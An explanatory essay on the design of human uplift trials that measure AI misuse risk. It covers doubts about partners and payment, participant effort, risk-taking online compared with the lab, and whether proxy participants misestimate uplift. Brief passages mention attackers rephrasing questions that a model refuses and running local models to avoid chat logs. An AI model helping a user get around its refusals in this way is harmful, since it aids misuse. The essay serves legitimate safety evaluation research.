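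Telling participants afterwards that they were deceived about a partner is ethical, but it also teaches them that such deception happens. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, deceived some of their participants about a partner and explained this at the end. The paper cites earlier research which found that deception in one study does not affect the validity of others. This is somewhat reassuring about experiments in general, but a worker who has learned that one "connecting to another participant" screen was false has a specific reason to doubt the next one.

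A typed conversation is much weaker evidence that a partner is human now that language models can write like people. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a participant starts out thinking there is an even chance that the partner is a person, then receives a fluent, relevant reply. If 95% of people and 5% of programs would produce such a reply, the participant should now be 95% confident that the partner is human. If 90% of programs could produce it, the participant's confidence should rise only to 51%. Participants in an AI trial also know that the researchers have a language model available, and using one as the partner would be cheaper than recruiting a second person.

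### How people treat a partner they think is a bot

Harrell and Traeger tested what happens when people believe a partner is artificial. Across two experiments, 4,171 American adults played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. The researchers told a random subset of participants that their partner was a bot and the rest that it was a person. In fact, every partner was a simple program that followed one of four strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the participant's previous move.

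In the first experiment, with 2,053 people, those who thought they were playing a bot cooperated less (odds ratio 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.60). At that ratio, someone who would cooperate with a person 60% of the time would cooperate with a bot 34% of the time. Participants also became less cooperative over time towards a bot that always cooperated than towards a supposed person who did the same. When partners always betrayed them, the pattern reversed, and by the seventh round participants were cooperating more with the bot. Harrell and Traeger suggest that participants may have been trying to trick the bot into cooperating, or that they tolerated behaviour from it that they would not accept from a person.

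Harrell and Traeger assigned the description of the partner at random, so their evidence of cause and effect is stronger than Eckel and Wilson's. However, they told people outright that the partner was a bot, and a suspicion might have a smaller effect. Some participants in the "human" group may also have guessed that their partner was not human. If so, the experiment probably understates the effect of firmly believing that the partner is a bot.

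Doubt about the partner can make people appear more trusting in one task and less cooperative in another. Eckel and Wilson's doubters were more willing to lend, perhaps because they counted on the researchers to return the money. Harrell and Traeger's participants cooperated less with bots, which they could betray without taking money from another person. Researchers therefore can't apply a single correction to both tasks.

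After the ten rounds, Harrell and Traeger paired participants with real people. Those who had played a supposed bot cooperated less with their new partner, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier behavior (odds ratio 0.48). An effect of that size would lower a 60% chance of cooperating to 42%. If hours of work with a chatbot had the same after-effect, the treatment arm of a team trial might collaborate less well than the control arm. That would be a real consequence of AI access, and attackers outside the trial might experience it too. But a scripted opponent in a game is very different from a helpful assistant, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

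### Which misuse tasks depend on a partner

Doubts about partners barely matter in trials like those of Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, where a participant's score did not depend on another participant's choices. They could matter somewhat if a trial let the control arm consult a human expert through a chat window, as a comparison for the chatbot. Participants who suspected that the expert was also a chatbot might ask fewer questions or check the answers differently.

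In a team task, participants have to share information, divide the work and rely on one another. They may do less of this if they think a teammate is a bot and, as with lost effort, the effect may differ between the arms. For example, pairs solving a harmless puzzle might succeed 40% of the time in the control arm and 55% in the treatment arm when they work together properly. Without proper teamwork, the control arm's rate might fall to 20%, but the treatment arm's only to 45%, because the chatbot can do some of a teammate's work. If doubt stopped 40% of pairs in each arm from collaborating, the measured success rates would be 32% and 51%, giving an estimated uplift of 19 percentage points instead of the true 15. The estimate would instead be too low if the chatbot's advice was useful only to teams that collaborated.

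Persuasion, manipulation and scam tasks depend most on participants believing that their partner is real, because success means changing another person's mind or behaviour. Researchers' choice of who plays the attacker and who plays the target determines whose doubts matter.

Some experiments, such as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, use participants only as targets of a model's persuasion. These experiments can measure how persuasive a model is, or how well a defence such as a warning works, but not human uplift, because no human attacker receives help. The targets' beliefs about the source can still affect the result, since a message may affect people differently if they think a person wrote it.

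In an uplift trial, participants play the attackers. The researchers may use a simulated target to avoid exposing anyone to manipulation. A participant who suspects this may see little point in writing a careful message. But Harrell and Traeger cite earlier research which found that people feel less guilt about exploiting machines than about exploiting people, so the same suspicion could make a law-abiding participant more willing to lie and, in that respect, more like a real scammer. If researchers tell participants that the target is simulated, they remove the uncertainty, but they then measure participants' ability to manipulate a simulation.

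If other participants play the targets, their doubts matter too. Suppose each target has a $5 bonus, and an attacker tries to persuade them to put it into a made-up investment. This is close to a trust game, and a target who thinks the researchers control the other side may hand over the money because they expect to get it back. Suppose also that, among targets who take the situation at face value, 20% pay an attacker without AI and 40% pay an attacker with AI. The true uplift is then 20 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates is 2. If 40% of targets have doubts, and 80% of the doubters pay whichever attacker they face, the recorded rates are 44% and 56%. If the doubters always refuse, the rates are 12% and 24%.

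In both cases the difference shrinks from 20 points to 12, because the doubters respond the same way to both kinds of attacker. The ratio falls to 1.3 if most doubters pay but stays at 2 if they all refuse. So a trial can understate the danger even when its targets seem very easy to deceive.

A trial should preserve the doubts that a real scam target would have. Someone who receives a real scam message may suspect that a machine wrote it or that the sender is lying, and this suspicion limits how much the AI helps the scammer. Results are distorted when participants think something a real target would not, such as "this is a study, so the researchers won't let me lose anything".

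The attackers' use of AI can also change how many targets become suspicious. In the scam example, suppose the model's polished messages lead 60% of targets in the treatment arm to conclude that the exchange is staged, compared with 40% in the control arm, and that all of these targets refuse to pay. The recorded rates are then 16% and 12%, and the apparent uplift is only 4 percentage points. Excluding everyone who expressed doubt would undo the random assignment, because it would remove more people from the treatment arm than from the control arm, and those who remained might be unusually trusting.

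## Doubt about payment and its effect on effort

A participant who is sure that every partner is real may still doubt that the researchers will pay. On-site participants can often collect cash before they leave, but remote participants have to trust a stranger to send the money after the work is done. Those who trust the researchers less have less reason to keep working.

### When it makes sense to stop

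Suppose the researchers promise a bonus for a correct answer. If money is the participant's only motive, another hour of work is worthwhile as long as

q × B × g > w

where q is the chance, in the participant's opinion, that the researchers will pay a bonus once it is earned, B is the bonus, g is the amount by which the hour raises the chance of a correct answer, and w is what the hour is worth to the participant for other work or leisure.

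For example, someone who values their time at $8 an hour attempts a long written task with a $100 bonus. The early hours add most to their chance of success.

| Hour | Added chance of success | Total chance of success | Value of the hour if payment is certain | Value if the chance of payment is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 30% | $30 | $15 |
| 2 | 20 points | 50% | $20 | $10 |
| 3 | 14 points | 64% | $14 | $7 |
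| 4 | 10 points | 74% | $10 | $5 |
| 5 | 7 points | 81% | $7 | $3.50 |
| 6 | 5 points | 86% | $5 | $2.50 |
| 7 | 3 points | 89% | $3 | $1.50 |

A participant who is certain of being paid works for four hours, which gives a 74% chance of success, and stops because a fifth hour is worth only $7. A participant who thinks there is a 50% chance of being paid stops after two hours, with a 50% chance of success. Halving the bonus to $50 would have the same effect.

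Most people also have other reasons to work, such as a sense of duty, gratitude for a flat fee or enjoyment of the task. *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) includes an extra term for these reasons in its model of effort. If they are worth $4 an hour to the participant in the example, the participant works six hours when payment is certain and four when the chance of payment is 50%. The chance of success falls from 86% to 74%, half the earlier drop.

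If participants receive a flat fee for any submission, working harder earns them nothing extra. Doubting that they will be paid then gives them a reason to quit, but it doesn't change the reward for working carefully.

### Low, uncertain, unrelated and disbelieved pay

Four problems with payment are easy to confuse. The pay may be low, uncertain (as when researchers announce that they will pay one participant in ten), or unrelated to performance. Or the researchers may promise good pay but participants don't believe them. In the calculation, low pay, uncertain pay and disbelief have the same effect, because each reduces q × B, but real participants respond to them differently. The evidence for reduced effort is strongest when pay is unrelated to performance and weaker when it is low or uncertain. There is hardly any direct evidence about disbelief.

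DellaVigna and Pope asked 9,861 workers on Mechanical Turk to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Everyone was due a flat $1, and most of the 18 groups had a further incentive to press faster. Compared with no extra pay, a tenth of a cent per 100 points raised scores by 24%, and a full cent raised them by 33%. Ten cents per 100 points raised scores only 7% above the one-cent level. Linking pay to performance therefore affected scores much more than raising the rate did.

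Workers put in slightly less effort when payment was uncertain than when it was guaranteed. Some had a 1% chance of earning $1 per 100 points, and others had a 50% chance of earning 2 cents, both worth 1 cent on average. These offers raised effort by 24% to 29%, compared with 33% for a guaranteed cent, according to *What motivates effort?* (2018), Mapping Ignorance's summary of the experiment. Delaying payment by two or four weeks also reduced effort.

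A worker who sees a one-in-ten chance of receiving a promised cent expects a tenth of a cent on average. If that worker tried as hard as those who were offered a tenth of a cent, these figures suggest the doubt would lower the score by about 7%. But the task always lasted ten minutes, so workers were mainly choosing how fast to press rather than whether to work for another hour.

Higher pay improved the work on a proofreading task. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) offered 1,000 workers 50 cents to find spelling mistakes in an article with 20 planted errors. A further $1 for finding most of the errors raised the average number found by 1.3, as did a further $1 paid regardless of how many they found. In several earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better.

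On Mechanical Turk, a researcher can reject poor work, which costs the worker the fee and damages their approval rating. Ho and colleagues suspected that this made even workers on a flat fee think they had to earn it. To test this, the researchers guaranteed some workers the fee if they found just one error. Among workers who weren't offered a bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors on average than those without it.

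Doubt about payment can therefore increase effort. Workers who aren't sure their work is good enough can improve their chance of being paid by trying harder, but extra effort won't help if the researcher doesn't pay anyone. Only doubt about whether the researcher will pay lowers q in the calculation, and a survey question such as "How confident are you that you will be paid?" would not distinguish it from workers' doubt about their own work.

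### Playing for nothing

Someone who completely disbelieves a promised bonus has no more financial incentive than someone who was never offered one. Experiments without a bonus therefore roughly show the largest effect disbelief could have on effort, though they leave out any resentment at being misled.

For *Economic Games on the Internet*, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) recruited 756 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one of four games. Everyone received 40 cents for taking part. Half could also earn up to $1 depending on the game's outcome, and the rest knew the outcome would not affect their pay.

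| Game | What players decide | Effect of real stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of a sum to give away | Average gift fell from 43.8% to 33.2% |
| Ultimatum | How much to offer a partner, who can reject the offer and leave both with nothing | Average offer rose from 46.1% to 49.7%, a borderline result; the lowest acceptable offer did not change significantly |
| Trust | How much to send to a partner, and how much to return | No significant change |
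| Public goods | How much to put into a pot that is doubled and shared equally | No significant change |

Giving costs nothing in a dictator game without stakes, so the fall in giving when stakes were added is unsurprising. In the ultimatum game, more players gave inconsistent answers when there were no stakes, accepting a low offer but rejecting a higher one. This smaller finding is closer to a loss of effort, since such answers may be a sign of carelessness. With about 95 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed modest effects in the other games. Amir and colleagues also admitted only people who answered every question about the rules correctly, which probably kept out the least attentive.

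Remote participants do not necessarily doubt payment more than laboratory participants do. In the Paris experiment described above, Hergueux and Jacquemet asked participants how confident they were of being paid as promised. The online group's average rating was 0.04 points lower than the laboratory group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66, from 271 answers). The implied margin of error runs from 0.22 points lower to 0.14 points higher.

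However, these participants had good reason to trust the researchers. They had all signed up with the same university laboratory, and the online group entered an address for a PayPal transfer at the start. Anonymous crowdworkers have much less reason to trust researchers. The result shows that a remote study can be as credible as one on site, but it does not show that this is true of every remote study.

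### Paying a few people at random

Researchers with large samples often pay only a few randomly chosen participants so that they can offer larger sums. *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* (March, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) tested this practice with ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Larger sums usually make people more cautious in this task, so participants' caution shows how seriously they take the money.

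Online, 3,582 people made the choices, knowing only that five of them would be paid. The average prize was worth about €120, so each person's expected payment was about 17 cents. In a laboratory, 60 people faced the same sums with a 1-in-15 chance of payment, and another 60 faced sums one-fifth as large with a 1-in-3 chance. Among full-time students, the size of the prize affected caution more than the chance of winning it. Among part-time students and non-students, neither had a significant effect. March and colleagues also estimated that online participants more often lost concentration and chose at random.

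Three of the four earlier experiments they review also found that the chance of payment made little difference. In the fourth, a 10% chance of payment significantly reduced caution. These were all decisions that people could make quickly. A participant can spend a minute considering a lottery carefully, as if the prize were certain. Ignoring the odds would be much harder during ten hours of work for an expected 17 cents.

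### Incentives in work with AI

Many studies of people working with AI don't pay for performance. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI help. Of the 88 that described their payments, 41 mentioned only base pay, and few explained how they had chosen the amount.

Adding a bonus doesn't reliably help. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 online volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food charity. Some could earn up to $1 depending on how graders rated their message, and $10 more if it was among the best 20. These payments increased writing time by 14% when people did the grading and by 8.8% when an AI model did. Spending more time writing was only weakly related to message quality.

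Other experiments found no benefit from bonuses. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that an accuracy bonus did not significantly change how often human raters were correct, whether they worked alone (67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it) or with an AI tool that searched for evidence (73.3% and 72.4%). Nor did the bonus make them rely on the AI any less when it was wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Offering 75 pence to the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect. The researchers suggest that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to win, or that people were already doing their best on a difficult task.

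Ho and colleagues' general explanation is that bonuses improve only work that gets better with more effort. If extra effort barely improves the work, neither the bonus nor doubt about it makes much difference. A novice who couldn't answer a specialist question even with an hour's thought loses little by giving up early. Doubt about payment should matter more when success depends on patience, as in checking a long plan or correcting a program that keeps failing.

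Checking an AI model's output takes this kind of patience, and people check less carefully when finding an error creates more work. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. They missed more errors than the other participants but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Missing more errors would hurt performance in a trial where one unnoticed error spoils the result, and the models often gave incorrect advice in the on-site biology trial.

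Rewarding people for working independently can also fail to make them more accurate. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues described above, 180 people identified distorted images with an AI's suggestions. A bonus for every image they solved themselves cut the share of suggestions they accepted without trying from 50.5% to 13%, but their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. They often chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer, and some said they did this just to collect the bonus. When the bonus applied only to images on which the AI was unsure, participants accepted 19.9% of suggestions, and their accuracy rose to 65.3%.

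### Being graded by AI

Grading participants' work with a model is much cheaper than paying people to grade it, but participants may behave differently if they know that a model will mark them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), AI grading cost $11.67, while having three graduate students grade the same work cost $6,480.

The 208 people in this experiment wrote captions for 20 images, which took about 75 minutes, and earned $1 for each caption ranked in the top 30%. Those who expected an AI grader wrote longer captions (251 characters on average instead of 229) in less time (85 seconds instead of 94). Human and AI graders both rated their captions worse for a given length. These participants were also 9.7 percentage points more likely to use outside tools, which would be contamination in the control arm of an uplift trial.

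In the fundraising experiment, AI grading reduced writing time by 12% to 14% among volunteers who cared less about food shortages, and performance pay did not prevent this. AI grading had no detectable effect on those who cared more. Abel and colleagues found that participants thought AI was worse at recognising a good message, and that this belief explained more of the lost effort than concerns about fairness did. Like doubt about payment, it weakens the link between working harder and earning more.

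### Tasks that last for hours

Most of the experiments above took minutes, so participants had little to gain by stopping early. At $8 an hour, five minutes pays 67 cents and ten hours pays $80. Many people will finish a short game even if they doubt the payment, because it is nearly over. In a long task they have to decide repeatedly whether to continue, and their opinion of the researchers can change. An unanswered email about payment on the second day may lower q for all the remaining hours.

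Dropout also accumulates over the length of a trial. Only 6 of the 208 people who logged in to the Paris experiment online, about 3%, left before the end. If a trial lost 3% of its remaining participants every half-hour, 46% would be gone after ten hours. Real dropout wouldn't be this regular, but a low rate in a short study is weak evidence that a long one will keep its participants.

Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting Interactive Experiments Online*, call dropout the most important challenge of online experiments in which participants interact. Losing people to frozen screens mostly adds expense. The uneven dropout described above is more serious, and it can occur when something in the experiment makes people leave. Arechar and colleagues concluded that the experiment itself probably didn't cause the dropout in their 28-minute sessions, but that is less reassuring for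 an uplift trial in which one arm has to work for hours without AI.

AI access can itself change how long people persist. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 354 online participants a series of fraction problems for a flat fee. Those who had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems skipped fewer of them than the control group did. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and on the last three problems these participants skipped 20%, compared with 11% in the control group. In a replication with 667 people, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be chance, although people who had used the assistant mainly to get answers skipped 13%.

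If the same thing happened in a misuse trial, participants with a model might get through the early steps easily and then give up sooner than the control arm at a step where the model couldn't help. Some of the gap in the first experiment may come from who was excluded. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a standard that the assistant made easier to meet. They excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants. The replication avoided this by testing people before they had access to the assistant.

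The clearest example with long, real tasks comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do (METR, 2026). It paid 57 experienced programmers $50 an hour, down from $150 in an earlier round, to work on their own open-source projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Many programmers refused to join this time because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study for the same reason. Some didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

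Nothing in METR's account suggests that these programmers doubted they would be paid. METR thinks they stayed out or withheld tasks mainly because they expected more from AI than before, and that the lower pay probably contributed. Because the missing people and tasks were those for which AI seemed most useful, METR believes its results understate how much AI speeds up the work. Participants can't withhold tasks in a misuse trial where the researchers set them, but those in the control group can still refuse to take part or stop early.

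### The persistence of an attacker

A determined attacker has much more reason to continue than a paid participant. In the example at the start of this section, the participant who was certain of payment stopped once another hour would add less than 8 percentage points to the chance of success. An attacker who valued success at $10,000 and an hour at the same $8 would keep going until another hour added less than 0.08 percentage points. That attacker might work for weeks on a problem that the participant gave up on after an afternoon.

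When participants quit early, the effect on the uplift estimate depends on what an attacker could do with more time. If someone without a model would eventually find the same information by searching, a trial that people abandon after four hours overstates how much the model raises the chance of success, although the model still saves time. If the model helps most at a late stage that few participants reach, the trial understates the uplift.

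In the fundraising experiment, AI grading reduced effort only among people who cared less about the cause, which suggests that committed people are less sensitive to study conditions. Attackers who care about their goal may likewise keep working under conditions that would make a proxy participant give up, though charity volunteers are a distant comparison. But an attacker with only a passing grievance may give up as quickly as a crowdworker who doubts the bonus, and a model that makes persistence unnecessary could help that person most.

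## Risk-taking when participants face no real danger

Attackers have more to lose than paid participants, and more reason to persist. A mistake could injure an attacker or lead to arrest, while a participant who makes the same mistake on a screen loses at most a bonus. Participants may therefore take risks that an attacker would avoid. Some researchers have found that people take more risks online than in a laboratory, which would make the problem worse in a remote trial.

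### Measuring risk aversion

A risk-averse person prefers a safer option to a riskier one that pays as much or slightly more on average. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, measured this with ten choices between Option A, which pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B, which pays either $3.85 or 10 cents. In each choice, the chance of getting the higher amount is the same for both options. That chance rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

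In the fifth row the chance is 50%, so the average payments are

Option A: 0.5 × $2.00 + 0.5 × $1.60 = $1.80

Option B: 0.5 × $3.85 + 0.5 × $0.10 = $1.98

Someone who cares only about the average payment chooses A in the first four rows and switches to B in the fifth. In the fourth row, A still pays 16 cents more on average. A more cautious person switches later. For example, if satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, Option A in the fifth row has a value of 1.34 and Option B only 1.14, and the person doesn't switch to B until the seventh row. The number of A choices, or safe choices, is a simple measure of risk aversion. Holt and Laury's participants made 5.2 on average.

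The menu also reveals careless answers. In the last row both payoffs are certain, so anyone who wants more money should choose $3.85 over $2.00. And because B improves relative to A with every row, someone who has switched to B has no good reason to switch back.

### Are people bolder online?

Shavit, Sonsino and Benzion (2001), in *A comparative study of lotteries-evaluation in class and on the Web*, asked 135 students how much they would pay for each of five simple lotteries. The 70 who answered on the web bid significantly more than the 65 who answered in class, as less risk-averse people would. Their bids also varied more, and the researchers concluded only that risk aversion "might be lower" online. Bids are also an unreliable measure of risk aversion. Holt and Laury point out that people ask high prices for lotteries they own and offer low prices for those they don't, so the same person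 can seem to like or dislike risk depending on whether they are selling or buying.

The Paris experiment provides better evidence, because Hergueux and Jacquemet divided one pool of volunteers between the two settings. They used the ten-row menu with prizes about ten times as large. The online group made 6.15 safe choices on average and the laboratory group 6.76, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p < 0.01). But about 25% of the online group chose inconsistently, compared with 9% of the laboratory group. Twenty-two people online and five in the laboratory chose a guaranteed €20 over a guaranteed €38.50.

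Careless answers can look like risk-taking on this menu, because someone answering at random would make only five safe choices on average, but carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. The published averages imply that the inconsistent online participants made about 6.1 safe choices, nearly the same as the rest of their group. When Hergueux and Jacquemet excluded all inconsistent participants, the averages were 6.18 online and 6.80 in the laboratory. Some careless answers could remain, because a person who hurriedly picks a switching point near the middle of the menu still looks consistent.

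The gap may also have little to do with supervision. The laboratory group received cash, while the online group received a PayPal transfer. Hergueux and Jacquemet suggest that people who had spent time and money travelling to the laboratory may have been keener to take some money home. When asked directly how willing they were to take risks, the two groups gave similar answers.

In a Dutch experiment, by contrast, online participants were more cautious than those in a laboratory. *Selection and Mode Effects in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments* (von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström, 2008) compared 178 students in a laboratory with 1,790 members of a national household panel who answered online. On average, the students switched to the riskier option when the chance of the higher prize reached 61.5%, while the online group switched at 70.4%.

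The researchers attributed this difference to the people rather than the setting. Among the 96 online participants who were aged 18 to 34 and had a university education, the average was 65.1%, not significantly different from the students' figure. In some laboratory sessions the experimenter stayed out of the room and people could leave as soon as they finished, which made no significant difference either. Inconsistent answers appeared in an average of 2.43 of the seven menus for the whole online group, but only 1.28 for its younger, university-educated members, close to the 1.21 for the laboratory students. A later analysis, *Experts in Experiments* (von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström, 2011), reached the same conclusion with a fuller statistical model. These checks are weaker than random assignment, since 96 people is a small group and the sessions without an experimenter in the room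 still took place in a laboratory.

Two later experiments did assign students at random and paid both groups the same way. Prissé and Jorrat (2022), in *Lab vs Online Experiments*, had 257 students make 20 lottery choices in a laboratory or on their own computers. Pin and Rotesi (2023), in *App-based experiments*, had 232 students complete a range of tasks in a laboratory or on a phone app.

| Experiment | Safe choices, laboratory | Safe choices, remote | Inconsistent, laboratory | Inconsistent, remote |
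|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hergueux and Jacquemet | 6.76 of 10 | 6.15 of 10 | 9% | 25% |
| Prissé and Jorrat | 11.05 of 20 | 12.01 of 20 | 46% | 42% |
| Pin and Rotesi | 5.24 | 5.12 | 7% | 22% |

Prissé and Jorrat's online group was, if anything, more cautious (p = 0.07, or 0.21 after adjusting for age, sex and test scores). But only about half the students who registered took part, and the lottery task had a 1-in-47 chance of determining a participant's payment. Pin and Rotesi found no significant difference on any of four measures of risk-taking. Their margin of error for the difference in safe choices runs from 0.57 fewer on the app to 0.33 more, so they could have missed a gap nearly as large as the one in Paris. Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues (2021), in *Lab-like findings from online experiments*, also used one pool of participants and found only small differences in behaviour, which were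 at most weakly significant.

The evidence that people take more risks online is therefore weak. It comes mainly from one well-designed experiment and an older one with a less reliable measure, and the later comparisons did not reproduce the effect. The choice of participants probably affects risk-taking more than whether they take part remotely or on site. A remote trial with a cross-section of adults could easily have more cautious participants than an on-site trial of students.

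The evidence that remote participants choose less carefully is somewhat better. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2022), in *Insurance demand experiments*, asked 1,730 people how much insurance they would buy in 12 situations with different prices and chances of loss. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk bought about as much on average as students in a laboratory. But their choices varied more, they more often bought either full insurance or none, and they reacted less when the price or the chance of loss changed. They passed attention checks at nearly the same rate as the students, and excluding the fastest respondents didn't reliably remove the differences. The crowdworkers and students were different kinds of people, so taking part remotely may not be the cause. Still, a group's average can look normal even when many of its members barely weigh the risks.

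### What boldness does to an uplift estimate

Lottery choices are a poor guide to what people will do in a misuse trial. *Do Measures of Risk Attitude in the Laboratory Predict Behavior Under Risk* reports that laboratory measures of risk attitude were related to financial decisions in the laboratory but not to the risks people took in their real finances, health and employment. Researchers cannot convert a gap of half a safe choice in a lottery task into a correction for an uplift estimate, but they can work out which decisions in a trial depend on attitudes to risk and in which arm those decisions matter more.

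Participants' willingness to take risks can affect measured uplift by changing whether they guess. Suppose participants take a 20-question test in which each wrong answer costs them a little money, and the researchers measure uplift by the number of correct answers. People in the control arm know 4 of the answers and have a hunch about 10 more. People in the treatment arm know 12 and have a hunch about 4 more. Hunches are right 40% of the time. If participants are cautious, they leave blank the questions they have only a hunch about, and the average score is 4 in the control arm and 12 in the treatment arm, an uplift of 8. If they are bold, they answer those questions too, and the averages rise to 8 and 13.6. This reduces the uplift to 5.6 and the ratio between the arms from 3 to 1.7.

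Willingness to guess matters more in the control arm because people without the model are unsure more often. People with the model may leave few questions blank anyway, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that AI advice makes people less willing to say they don't know. Correct answers gained by guessing would be of little use to an attacker whose plan needs several guesses to be right, because three such guesses are all right only 6% of the time. A test that credits lucky guesses can therefore make people without the model look more capable than they are, and understate uplift.

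Only participants in the treatment arm have to decide whether to check the model's advice. Suppose a participant can earn $20, the advice is wrong 10% of the time, and checking it would catch any error but takes effort worth $3. Checking gives a sure $17, while skipping the check gives a 90% chance of $20, or $18 on average. Someone indifferent to risk skips the check. A cautious person whose satisfaction is the square root of the payoff values the sure $17 at 4.12 and the gamble at 4.02, and so checks.

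Small errors add up over a long task. If a plan uses five pieces of advice, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, all five are right only 59% of the time. A treatment arm that would succeed 50% of the time with careful checking would then succeed about 30% of the time without it. If the control arm succeeds 20% of the time, the measured uplift would be 10 percentage points instead of 30. Attackers who could be injured by a mistake have a much stronger reason to check the advice than participants who could lose $20, although they may not know how.

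Participants in both arms may also choose a fast method over a safe one, because nobody gets hurt by a written plan. Suppose the model raises the success rate of the fast method from 30% to 40%, and that of the safe method, which takes many careful steps, from 10% to 40%. If everyone in the trial uses the fast method, the measured uplift is 10 points, but an attacker who insists on the safe method gains 30. If the model instead helped more with the fast method, the trial would overstate the uplift for that attacker.

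### Real stakes and imagined ones

Neither remote nor on-site trials can reproduce the danger an attacker faces, and even financial losses have to be small. Von Gaudecker and colleagues included lotteries in which participants could lose money, but capped losses at the fee for taking part. Researchers can ask participants to imagine higher stakes, but this works only if people know how they would behave in real danger.

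Holt and Laury tested this with money. They multiplied the prizes on their menu by 20, 50 and 90, and had people choose both for imaginary prizes and for cash.

| Size of prizes | Safe choices, imaginary prizes | Safe choices, real prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times the original | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious as real prizes grew, but hardly changed their choices as imaginary prizes grew. In the largest set of prizes, Option A paid at least $144, while Option B paid either $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people who made these choices for real money never chose Option B when it might pay $9. Holt and Laury concluded that people underestimate how strongly they will avoid risk when a lot is at stake. Only 37 people played for the two largest sets of real prizes, and all of them answered the imaginary version first, although sessions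 with the smallest of the three sets showed no order effect.

Other researchers have found that real money makes little difference. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave private investors, professional investors and students four standard risk tasks, and found no significant difference in choices between those who played for money and those who did not. Von Gaudecker and colleagues also saw very similar choices for real and imaginary prizes, though they paid out on the lotteries for only one participant in ten. Imaginary stakes may be good enough for the modest sums in most experiments but not for large ones.

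Injury and arrest are also losses, which people treat differently from gains. Laury found that with imaginary payments, more than half of the people who avoided risk when they could win became risk-seeking when they could lose. This reversal was much less common with cash. A participant told to imagine the danger of arrest might therefore take more risks than someone who faces it. This inference goes well beyond experiments with money, but a trial has no way to test it directly.

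### Do proxy participants overstate or understate uplift?

Researchers use students, professionals or subject experts in place of attackers. According to Paskov and colleagues, how much this distorts the estimate depends on how well the task and incentives reproduce the behaviour that matters. Attackers' fears and motives suggest errors in opposite directions.

The argument from fear concludes that trials overstate uplift:

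1. Attackers fear arrest, and a record of their conversations with a model could expose them.
2. This fear makes some of them avoid the model, or ask it only vague questions.
3. Proxy participants have permission to ask, so they use the model freely.
4. The trial therefore measures a larger benefit than those attackers would get.

Many attackers probably fear exposure, but it is less clear that this fear would deter them from using AI in particular. Internet searches also leave records, so the same fear could hold back an attacker who uses only the internet. An attacker who runs an openly available model on their own computer leaves no chat records with a company, and one who expects to die in the attack may not care about records.

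A trial can't show how many attackers would avoid AI out of caution, because the researchers give the treatment arm a model and invite them to use it. Criminal cases could help, but they give a skewed picture because chat logs are most likely to turn up when the offender wasn't worried about leaving them, and attackers who avoided AI leave none.

Even if the argument is correct, it applies to the average attacker. Suppose the model raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, but half of all attackers are afraid to use it. The average uplift is then 15 percentage points, but attackers who use the model still gain 30. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the 30-point figure as well, since a single successful attack may be a disaster.

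The argument from motive concludes that trials understate uplift:

1. A committed attacker wants to succeed more than a participant wants a bonus.
2. Commitment leads the attacker to practise with the model, rephrase questions it refuses and check its answers.
3. This extra effort improves the attacker's chances more with the model than without it.
4. The trial therefore measures a smaller benefit than the attacker would get.

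Practice may affect how much uplift participants show. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift because they do not know how to use the tools, but might succeed after six months of learning about them. A law-abiding recruit may also accept a refusal that a malicious user would try to get around.

The claim that effort helps more with a model is the weak point, because a committed attacker without one would also search longer and more carefully. Suppose a trial finds success rates of 20% without the model and 50% with it, an uplift of 30 points. If commitment would raise those rates to 25% and 75%, the true uplift is 50 points and the trial understates it. If commitment would raise them to 40% and 60%, the true uplift is 20 points and the trial overstates it. As with participants who quit early, the direction of the error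 depends largely on whether a determined person could find the same information by searching.

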